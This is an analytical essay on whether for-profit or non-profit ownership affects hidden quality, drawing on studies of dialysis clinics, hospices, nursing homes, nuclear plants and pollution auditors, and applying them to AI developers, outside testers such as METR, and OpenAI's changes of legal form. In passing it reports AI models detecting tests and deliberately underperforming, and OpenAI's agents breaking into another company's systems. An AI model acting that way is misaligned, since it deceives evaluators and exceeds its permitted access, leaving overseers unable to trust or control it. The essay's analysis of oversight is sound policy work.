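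At the time, Medicare paid separately for each unit of certain drugs. After a clinic was bought, its doses of the most important one, which treats anaemia, more than doubled. The clinics also switched from one iron supplement to a medically interchangeable one that came in larger vials. Medicare paid for everything in an opened vial, even if the clinic threw most of it away, so a clinic that took 25 mg from each of four vials could bill for 400 mg of the new supplement but only 250 mg of the old one.

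The clinics replaced nurses with less-trained technicians, and each employee looked after about 12% more patients. The patients did worse.

| Outcome | Before or on average | Change after purchase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital during a given month | 14.1% | 0.6 points higher | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| On the transplant list or transplanted within a year | 12.7% | 1.1 points lower | 0.2 to 2.0 |
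| Alive after a year | 74.6% | 1.3 points lower | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Blood cleaned to the accepted standard | 88.1% | 1.8 points higher | 0.9 to 2.8 |

Only the last row shows a clear improvement. Clinics had to include in every bill a measure of how well they cleaned the patient's blood, and a chain could improve that measure by setting a standard for all its clinics. They did not have to report their efforts to get patients transplants, and a clinic loses a customer when a patient receives a kidney.

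The main concern about these results is that chains might have bought clinics whose patients were about to get worse. But drug doses showed no unusual trend before the purchases and rose within about six months afterward, which fits a change of policy much better than a decline in patients' health. New patients at the purchased clinics were, if anything, slightly healthier than before, so the harm may be greater than the study estimates.

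Some of the clinics had been non-profits and others had been small companies, which allows a test that few other studies offer. All of them lost their independence when a chain bought them, but only the former non-profits also lost their non-profit status. If that status had been protecting patients, the former non-profits should have deteriorated much more than the former small companies. On most measures, both groups changed by about the same amount. The former non-profits did increase their drug doses and use of technicians more, mainly because the small companies had already been behaving more like chains. Eliason and colleagues conclude that losing non-profit status mattered less than being bought by a chain.

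The chains' size got them discounts on the anaemia drug, which made this behaviour more profitable. An independent clinic that gave the same doses would have earned only 55% as much from the drug, so a small for-profit clinic had less to gain from overusing it, even if its owner cared only about money. The drug accounted for half of the increase in profit after a chain bought a clinic.

Direct comparisons of owners also show a small gap or none. For patients who started dialysis between 1998 and 2003, *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar risks of death at both types of clinic. For-profit clinics cleaned the blood better and had fewer patients on the transplant list. Eliason and colleagues found the same pattern after clinics were bought.

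*Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* found that patients at non-profit dialysis clinics went to hospital 5% less often than patients at for-profit ones. The difference fell to zero (95% confidence interval 3% less often to 2% more often) after adjustment for region, how long the owner had held the clinic, and the care patients had received before starting dialysis. Adjusting for earlier care is reasonable, because patients who had seen a kidney specialist early were healthier from the start, which was not the clinics' doing. But the adjustment for length of ownership is debatable. If frequent sales are one of the ways for-profit ownership harms patients, this adjustment removes part of the harm the study was meant to measure.

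### Hospices

Hospices care for people near death, often at home. Medicare patients who choose hospice agree to give up treatment aimed at a cure. The number of for-profit hospices in the United States grew from 624 in 1999 to more than 3,300 in 2019. The government and whistleblowers have brought many lawsuits accusing hospices of admitting people who weren't dying.

The accusation is plausible because of how Medicare pays. In 2020 a hospice received about $199 a day for the first 60 days and about $150 a day after that, before regional adjustments. Its costs are highest at the beginning and end of a stay. Suppose those two periods add $3,000 to the cost of a stay and ordinary care costs $120 a day. A patient who dies after 20 days brings in $3,985 and costs $5,400, so the hospice loses $1,415. One who lives for 120 days brings in $20,955 and costs $17,400, so it gains $3,555. Patients with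 dementia are financially attractive because they often live longer than expected. Stays at for-profit hospices are about 30 days longer on average.

*Dying or Lying?* (Gruber, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared people with dementia who lived in the same postal area but were diagnosed at different times, before or after a for-profit hospice opened nearby. For each patient who entered a for-profit hospice because one was available, Medicare saved about $29,000 over the following five years, mostly on nursing facilities and home health care. These patients also had fewer operations, pressure ulcers and hospital stays for infections.

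Their risk of death rose by 9 percentage points, which would be alarming in a nursing home. But Gruber and colleagues don't treat the extra deaths as proof of bad care, because people enter a hospice knowing that it won't try to prolong their lives. Hospital bills can't show whether a patient with advanced dementia really made that choice or a relative made it after talking to the hospice's sales staff.

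The best evidence on ownership comes from patients who would have gone to a non-profit hospice if the for-profit one hadn't opened. Gruber and colleagues separated these patients from those who would have gone to no hospice, and found no major difference in quality or treatment between for-profit and non-profit hospices. The savings and the extra deaths came mainly from patients who would otherwise have had no hospice, so they depended on whether someone entered a hospice and hardly at all on who owned it.

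This is the most favourable result for companies in the health care evidence. Companies expanded a service that saved public money, while the number of non-profits barely grew over the same 20 years. The result assumes that hospices opened where they did for reasons unrelated to how local dementia patients were about to fare. The number of visits is also a crude measure of care for dying patients. In Californian data, both kinds of hospice made about one visit every two days, but for-profit hospices varied more, so an average could hide some very bad ones.

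### When non-profits copy companies

The arithmetic above applies to non-profit hospices too. If companies admit most of the people who will live for months, a non-profit is left with those who die within weeks, on whom it loses money. It can shrink, ask donors to cover the loss, or start looking for longer-lived patients itself. Its managers may choose the last of these with the best intentions, to save the hospice from bankruptcy.

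In a study published in 2000, Mark Duggan examined how Californian hospitals responded when the state began paying extra to those that treated many poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones. Both took in the poor patients who had become profitable and left the unprofitable ones to public hospitals. Eliason and colleagues cite this as evidence that non-profit hospitals are no more altruistic than for-profit ones. In a later paper, Duggan found that the non-profits with many for-profit hospitals nearby had responded most strongly.

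Copying makes the other studies harder to interpret. Suppose that non-profits' care would score 80 if they were alone, and companies' care would score 60. If competition pulls the non-profits down to 65, a researcher who compares neighbours will measure a gap of 5 and conclude that ownership hardly matters, even though the arrival of companies lowered the non-profits' care by 15 points. A good non-profit could instead force nearby companies up to 75, and the researcher would again measure a gap of 5.

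Competition can also restrain owners if customers can leave. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta in which nursing homes owned by private equity increased their nursing staff where they had many competitors and reduced it where they had few. In dialysis, competition made no difference. Over 98% of patients were at the same clinic from one month to the next, and they were no more likely to leave after a chain bought it. Many had no other clinic nearby, or were too ill to travel farther three times a week.

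### Where the gap is widest

If profit mainly harms quality that nobody can see, the gap between for-profit and non-profit providers should be widest for frail patients in services that are hard to judge. The mortality estimates only partly fit this pattern.

| Service | Comparison | Risk of death | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospitals | For-profit with non-profit | 2% higher (0.3% to 3.8%) | Unrecorded illness |
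| Australian care homes, cities | For-profit with non-profit | 13% higher (9% to 18%) | Unrecorded frailty |
| American nursing homes | Private equity with other for-profit | 11% higher (3% to 18%) | Firms choose which homes to buy |
| American dialysis clinics | For-profit with non-profit | Similar | Unrecorded illness |
| American dialysis clinics | After purchase by a chain with before | About 5% higher within a year (1% to 9%) | Chains choose which clinics to buy |

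Nursing homes have the largest gaps between types of owner, as the theory predicts. Dialysis patients are also very ill, and few of them can tell whether their clinic is trying to get them a transplant, yet death rates were similar across types of owner. Hospice patients with dementia are the frailest of these groups, but the two kinds of hospice hardly differed in how they served them. Frailty alone evidently doesn't produce a gap. The owner also needs a way to make money from worse care, which Medicare's payment rules provided in some services but not others.

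The pattern is much clearer across tasks within the same organisation. After a change of owner, nursing homes improved their registered nurse staffing but got worse at basic nursing, and dialysis clinics got better at cleaning blood but worse on transplants. In each case, regulators measured the part that improved. Eliason and colleagues mention a similar result for restaurants, which got better health inspection ratings after private equity firms bought them. Diners and inspectors can see a dirty kitchen or its rating more easily than a family can see whether staff turned a relative in bed during the night.

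Publishing the results helps less than one might hope. The American government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2009. Homes that private equity firms bought lost a little under a tenth of a star on average, but earlier studies found that families paid little or no attention to such ratings when choosing a home. The ratings for short stays also left out deaths. Owners did respond to the measures that their income depended on.

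The studies also separate the effects of ordinary for-profit ownership, of debt and a quick sale, and of belonging to a chain, which critics of profit often treat as one. The gaps between ordinary for-profits and non-profits are modest and inconsistent, and most of the evidence for them comes from comparisons that unrecorded illness could distort. Debt and a quick sale seem to be worse. In the private equity nursing homes, interest payments more than tripled, and the drop in quality came mainly from homes with large debts. Belonging to a chain can also do harm, as it did in dialysis, but it can't explain the deaths in nursing homes. In the five largest nursing home deals, the chains already had over 100 homes each and stayed about the same size, yet the estimated effect on deaths was 4.1 percentage points, larger than for all the deals together.

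These results support the claim that profit lowers hidden quality, because a stronger profit motive led to cuts where nobody was checking. They give much less support to the non-profit form as the remedy. A founder who wanted to avoid the worst outcomes could also run a company with little debt and patient shareholders, and a non-profit can also take on debt and owe interest.

### How AI differs

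Bad health care usually harms the patient, and someone who pays for the care has at least some reason to mind. Medicare doesn't want to pay for infections, and a daughter who discovers a pressure ulcer can move her mother. Much of the harm from unsafe AI could fall on people who never bought it, so companies might neglect safety more than nursing homes do. But the non-profits in these studies mostly had to avoid neglecting their own patients, so we can't tell from the studies whether their managers would take as much trouble to protect strangers.

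Government payers also have more power over hospices and dialysis clinics than any single buyer has over AI developers. A government agency set the price of a day in a hospice and could change it when providers took advantage of it. In 2011 Medicare stopped paying dialysis clinics for each unit of the anaemia drug and began paying a fixed amount for the whole treatment, which removed most of the reason to give patients too much of it.

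Similar evidence would also be very hard to gather for AI developers. Gupta and colleagues could use distance to form comparable groups of patients because there were thousands of homes and people chose one nearby. Nothing like distance divides AI customers this way, since anyone with an internet connection can use any of the leading models. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in their founders, money and technology as well as their legal form. Even with 1,674 purchased homes and millions of patients, the estimate of extra deaths ranged from 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. If one of six AI developers were a non-profit and had no serious accident for ten years, nobody could tell whether its legal form was the reason.

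## Whether ownership still matters when safety can be checked

A government could test each AI model, penalise developers whose models fall short, and let the rest stay in business, whether they are companies or non-profits. This would cover every developer, including those whose shareholders would never give up their profits, and companies could still sell shares to pay for chips. Officials wouldn't have to guess whether a founder or trustees sincerely cared about safety, and they could tighten the rules as tests improved.

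Some evidence from health care supports relying on safety checks rather than on non-profit ownership. Testing donated blood made transfusions safer whoever collected it, and dialysis clinics got better at the treatment that Medicare measured even after large chains bought them. If regulators could measure every aspect of an AI model's safety that well, they would have little reason to care who owned its developer.

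### How large a fine has to be

The founder in the case for non-profit provision delivered a quality of b in a company and b/d in a non-profit. Here b is how much she minds falling short of her promise, and d is what a dollar of perks is worth to her. Suppose a regulator now fines her f, on average, for each unit of shortfall. This expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance that inspectors discover the shortfall. In a company she chooses q to maximise

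P − q²/2 − b(1 − q) − f(1 − q)

and stops at q = b + f. In a non-profit the fine comes out of money that she could otherwise spend on perks, so she maximises

d[P − q²/2 − f(1 − q)] − b(1 − q)

and stops at q = b/d + f. She never goes above 1, which is all she promised.

The last column of the table shows how often inspectors have to discover a shortfall when the penalty is 2 per unit. The earlier comparison of fines, with b at 0.4 and d at 0.5, left this out.

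| Expected fine | Quality in a company | Quality in a non-profit | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Once the expected fine reaches 0.6, ownership makes no difference. But getting full quality from a company requires three times the chance of detection that a non-profit requires, so ownership matters most when regulators rarely detect violations.

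A higher penalty can make up for weak inspection only to a point. If inspectors discover one shortfall in 20, the penalty has to be 12 per unit to get the company to deliver full quality. A company that delivered 0.4 and got caught would then owe 7.2, nearly all of the 7.60 that its buyers paid in the milder of the earlier examples. If inspectors discover only one in 50, the same company would owe 18, and its owner would let it go bankrupt rather than pay.

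The formulas also assume that a fine does not change the founder's conscience. There is reason to doubt this, because Israeli parents picked up their children later once day-care centres began to fine them for lateness. If a fine of 0.2 reduced b from 0.4 to 0.1, quality would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 in the company and from 0.8 to 0.4 in the non-profit. The non-profit's quality would fall further because it depends more on the founder's conscience. A regulator who suspects that fines have this effect should avoid small ones.

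### Work that nobody measures

A fine for unsafe AI can apply only to the kinds of safety that inspectors measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can do damage. An employee with limited attention who is paid for only the results her employer can measure takes time from her other tasks. A teacher who earns a bonus for exam scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the exam doesn't cover. The paper shows that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, even when he can measure part of the work accurately.

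Their idea fits into the founder's model if quality is split into x, the safety that inspectors can measure, and y, the safety that they can't. The same few experts work on both, so more work on one makes the other more expensive. In this invented example, the total cost is x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2, and the founder minds a shortfall in either part as much as before. The regulator can fine her only for a shortfall in x.

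| Expected fine on the measured part | Company, measured part | Company, hidden part | Non-profit, measured part | Non-profit, hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Ownership still matters for the hidden part of safety, even when the other part is checked well. As the fine rises, an inspector would see steady progress in both organisations while the hidden part got worse. At a fine of 0.4, the company has stopped working on the hidden part altogether. The non-profit also cuts its hidden work, but its lead over the company there stays at roughly 0.3 however high the fine goes. Whether the fine does any good depends on how much harm each part prevents.

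The damage occurs because the same experts do both kinds of work. If separate teams did them, a fine on one would not affect the other, so Holmström and Milgrom suggested assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Sometimes the two kinds of work help each other. If a compulsory test requires a developer to record everything its agents do, the developer can also search those records for problems that no rule mentions.

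### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule can also shift safety work from one firm to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for use in hospitals. Both firms care only about making money, and they share the revenue, which is higher when the product is safer.

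In a simple example, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 4, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each firm adds 1, so the product reaches 2. Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, which is less than the 2 they reach without a rule. The developer moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 whatever happens, so it can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.6.

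| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the product | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and product 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The product is less safe with the weak rule than with no rule. The last row shows the other main result of Laufer and colleagues. If the regulator sets suitable standards for both firms, each can rely on the other to do its share, and both earn more than without rules.

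Non-profit status alone wouldn't stop the developer from doing this. A manager who valued each dollar at 50 cents would still prefer 3.20 to 3, unless she also cared about the product's safety for its own sake. The model also favors regulation by assuming that regulators can measure safety exactly and that the specialist can add whatever the developer left out. If a fault arises early in development, as Apollo Research argues about OpenAI's agents, a specialist such as a hospital software firm probably can't remove it.

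### Seeing the work and answering for the result

Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested two protections for buyers in a large laboratory experiment, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). Each buyer had a small or a large problem, and only the seller knew which. The seller could provide a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems, or an expensive one that fixed both. In some versions of the game, liability forced the seller to provide a treatment that worked. In others, buyers could see which treatment they had received (verifiability), so the seller couldn't provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one.

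In theory, either liability or verifiability could be enough. If buyers can see which treatment they get, a seller can win their trust by setting prices that earn the same profit on both treatments, so it has no reason to pick the wrong one. In practice, liability made a large difference and verifiability a minor one at best. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

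The verifiability result should worry anyone who hopes to make AI safe by requiring developers to publish a list of the tests they ran. Buyers could see from such a list what work they paid for, as they could under verifiability in the experiment, but not whether the work was enough. The liability result is harder to apply to AI, because the experiment's rules enforced liability perfectly. A court would first have to recognise that a model was unsafe and that the developer was responsible.

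### Nuclear plants with new owners

Nuclear power offers a real-world test in an industry that is strictly regulated and can endanger people who live nearby. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Regulators had previously set prices to cover the utilities' costs. Many of the utilities already had shareholders, so the change strengthened the profit motive but didn't replace non-profits with companies. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

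Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious penalties from the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which could have led to more accidents.

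Hausman explains this by the income owners lose when a reactor is shut down. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day out of service costs its owner $480,000. A safety problem that causes a long shutdown is therefore very expensive, and the new owners, unlike the utilities, bore most of that cost themselves.

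The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this research's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, there is no sign that everyday safety got worse, which counts against the view that a stronger profit motive always makes a dangerous industry more careless.

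Hausman's caveats limit what this means for AI. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe, so Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a disaster. An owner's liability for a disaster is limited, so its incentive to prevent one is too weak. The explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it may not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway, because the owner has little future profit to protect. An AI company running out of money would be in the same position as that owner.

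### What testers can check in an AI model

Testers are best at measuring what a model can do on tasks with clear answers, such as finding a known flaw in a program. Two teams that give the same model the same tasks should get similar results. Testers can also try known methods of misuse and count how often they work. These checks have affected what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

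Counting failures in tests works less well when failures are rare. If a model withstands all 3,000 attempts to make it misbehave, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar attempts. A model that handled a billion such requests a day could still fail nearly a million times a day. The estimate also holds only if real users behave like the testers, and the most worrying situations may be ones that no tester thought of.

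A model can also make test results unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often detect tests and find loopholes in them. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use. It might also underperform on a dangerous task, so that a tester who saw only the score would underestimate its ability. Nursing home managers who know an inspector's schedule can mislead her too, but she can return unannounced. AI testers can try to make a test look like ordinary use, but they can't be sure the model hasn't detected it.

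The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of their models' good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught a model to behave well or only to do well on the tests. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but AI developers' claims are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A regulator could still fine a developer for failing a specific test, but the developer would then focus on passing that test, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom warned about.

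### Looking inside a developer

Some information relevant to safety exists only inside the developer, such as how much its own AI is speeding up its research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix problems. The non-profit METR studied this speedup at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews and an examination of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

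In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from test scores was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

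The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also used informal polls, in which employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered such answers hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report.

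Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than it considered ideal. Eight months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic report with just five redactions, and thought that none of them hid much that the public needed to understand the risk.

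In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that publishing the details would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. The concern about helping others go faster would apply equally to a non-profit developer. Protecting commercial secrets would matter less to a non-profit, though it would still matter if the non-profit was trying to stay ahead of its rivals.

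Inside access did reveal something outsiders couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up of its research from AI was significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

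Although Anthropic is a mission-controlled company with a legal duty to weigh a public benefit, readers of its August report still needed an outsider, METR, to tell them how close the figure was. METR needed only access to do that, not fines or legal power. But because of the redactions, METR's readers can't check most of its evidence either. They are in much the same position as people who pay for a safety test and never see the laboratory, so the question of whether ownership matters now applies to the testers.

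### Who chooses and pays the tester

A tester can fail the public by doing careless work or by going easy on the developer. In the founder's model, non-profit status discourages careless work, because the head of a non-profit gains less from saving money on tests. But it only partly reduces the temptation to please a customer. Suppose a tester makes a surplus of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to lose the contract if it publishes a damaging report. Publishing would cost an owner $1 million a year. With d at 0.5, it would cost the head of a non-profit the equivalent of $500,000 a year, which is still a strong reason to soften the report. If the developer couldn't choose its tester and someone else paid the fee, neither would lose money by publishing.

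Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an arrangement of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could cause heavy pollution had to hire an auditor to measure it three times a year. The law had safeguards on paper, such as that auditors could lose their licence for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories could often buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all. A suspicious number of reported readings lay just below the legal limit.

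The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from another agency repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

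Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 6%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Some private audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms even though their owners were the same.

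This is strong evidence that terms can matter more than ownership, though it doesn't compare for-profit auditors with non-profit ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also mention a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

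AI testing has adopted only part of the Gujarat system. METR charges no fee, so it has no fees to lose, but it still needs the companies to give it access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

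Anthropic now offers testers three levels of access. Six METR employees have the highest, with office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both are non-profits, so the difference in their freedom to report bad news comes from the terms they negotiated, not their legal form. CNA reports that Anthropic is also arranging tests with Faculty, a for-profit business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

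Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to be independent, for instance by owning no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Applied strictly, such a rule favours testers funded by donations. A for-profit tester would need a customer other than the developer, such as a government, an insurer or a large buyer of AI.

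*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that even METR is far from independent, with too few staff and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

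The nondistribution constraint doesn't address any of these complaints. A researcher may hesitate to embarrass a friend even if nobody can profit from her silence. METR's record is partly reassuring. In May it wrote publicly that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in October it got more access. But unlike a bank, which can't turn away its government supervisor, Anthropic could stop inviting METR after a more damaging report.

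### Testers funded by AI wealth

Evaluators funded by donations do not need a fee from the developer, but where the donors' money comes from remains a question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, had granted Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

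Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from a fortune made at Facebook, but much of the next wave of donations may come from shares in AI companies. The foundation's head, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, as Anthropic has since done. Similarly, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, which would provide $37 billion a year if they gave away a tenth.

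A donor who owns shares in an AI developer can create a conflict of interest that a tester's accounts wouldn't show. If a damning report lowered the share price by 5%, a donor with $2 billion in shares would lose $100 million, nearly three times Redwood's grant. The donor may care enough about safety to accept the loss, and the tester may never think about it, but the tester still has an incentive to soften its findings, as it would if the developer paid its fee. METR partly avoids this conflict by refusing gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but similar money could still reach a tester through a foundation.

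TNW also raises the concern that the budget for testing would shrink whenever AI shares fell. A foundation that gave away a tenth of its $10 billion in AI shares each year would have $1 billion to spend, but only $500 million if the share price halved. Developers short of money might be cutting their own safety work at the same time. Foundations could protect testers by selling AI shares early or by giving testers endowments. A tester that spends $20 million a year would need an endowment of about $400 million if it drew 5% annually.

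Berger defends philanthropic funding because governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also notes that the American and British state institutes have struggled to keep their staff. These are good reasons to use donations as a stopgap. A compulsory charge on developers, paid into a common fund as in Gujarat, would be steadier and would prevent any single company from having leverage over its tester. A charge of 0.1% on the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering would have brought in more than twice Redwood's grant.

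Financial auditing already combines for-profit and non-profit ownership. After a series of accounting scandals, a 2002 American law put the auditors of listed companies, which remain for-profit firms, under a private non-profit body that decides which firms may do audits, investigates those firms and sets fines. AI testing could work the same way, with companies doing much of the testing and a non-profit or public body assigning the work and repeating some of it.

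A safety review of an AI company is harder to repeat than a pollution audit. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few weeks later. A second team at Anthropic would need the same secret evidence that METR saw. Even then, a different answer wouldn't show that either team had been careless, since METR's own staff read that evidence together and still disagreed.

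## What has happened to AI developers under each form

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that began as a non-profit, so its history is the closest thing to a test of whether a frontier developer can remain one. It has changed form twice in ten years, both times saying it needed more money than its existing form could raise.

| Period | Form | What investors could earn | Examples of money raised |
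|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Nothing | $137 million in cash donations |
| 2019–2025 | Company controlled by the non-profit | A capped return, at first up to 100 times the investment | More than $13 billion from Microsoft |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation | No limit | $41 billion from SoftBank |

### Why donations fell short

Greg Brockman and Sam Altman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who founded it with them, thought this would sound hopeless. He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company.

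OpenAI (2024) reported total donations of $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. Together, these came to only about a quarter of what the founders had announced.

Musk stopped his quarterly donations to OpenAI in 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit arm. Reid Hoffman, another donor, helped cover salaries. In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of their 2026 trial. One of the major donors was Alameda Research, a trading firm that collapsed with FTX in 2022.

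In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, over 70 times its cash donations. OpenAI has an interest in making its non-profit years look unsustainable, because it has had to defend its later change of structure. But Musk, its main opponent in court, had also written in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The company it set up that year capped investors' returns. Someone who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. This dealt with the danger that a few investors might own most of the world's wealth. The cap did little about hidden quality, because an investor whose return was still below it gained as much from a dollar saved on testing as a shareholder in any other company.

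OpenAI added rules that only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Brockman, who was on the board in 2019, revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The nondistribution constraint did not stop OpenAI's subsidiary from giving him shares.

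### How a company drifts from its purpose

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a listed company can abandon a social purpose that most of its shareholders support, a process they called "amoral drift".

Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share because it plans to scrap a safety programme. Scrapping it would do $30 million of harm to the public, and each shareholder counts a dollar of that harm as 50 cents. A sole owner with the same values would refuse the offer, because she would gain $10 million but feel responsible for harm she counts as $15 million.

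A shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling to the bidder. If there is one chance in 100,000 that her decision settles the outcome, selling causes $300 of harm on average. She gives that harm half weight, counting it as $150, so she sells. When all the shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds, even though each would have refused it as sole owner. Managers who fear such a bid may scrap the programme themselves to keep the share price up. Hart and Zingales add that many directors mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximise that price.

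Their remedies take power away from shareholders, for instance by giving it to a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. Outside shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but a frontier developer can't operate without its researchers and its supplier of computing power. The chapter calls these two groups "superstakeholders", and both usually hold large stakes in the developer's future profits.

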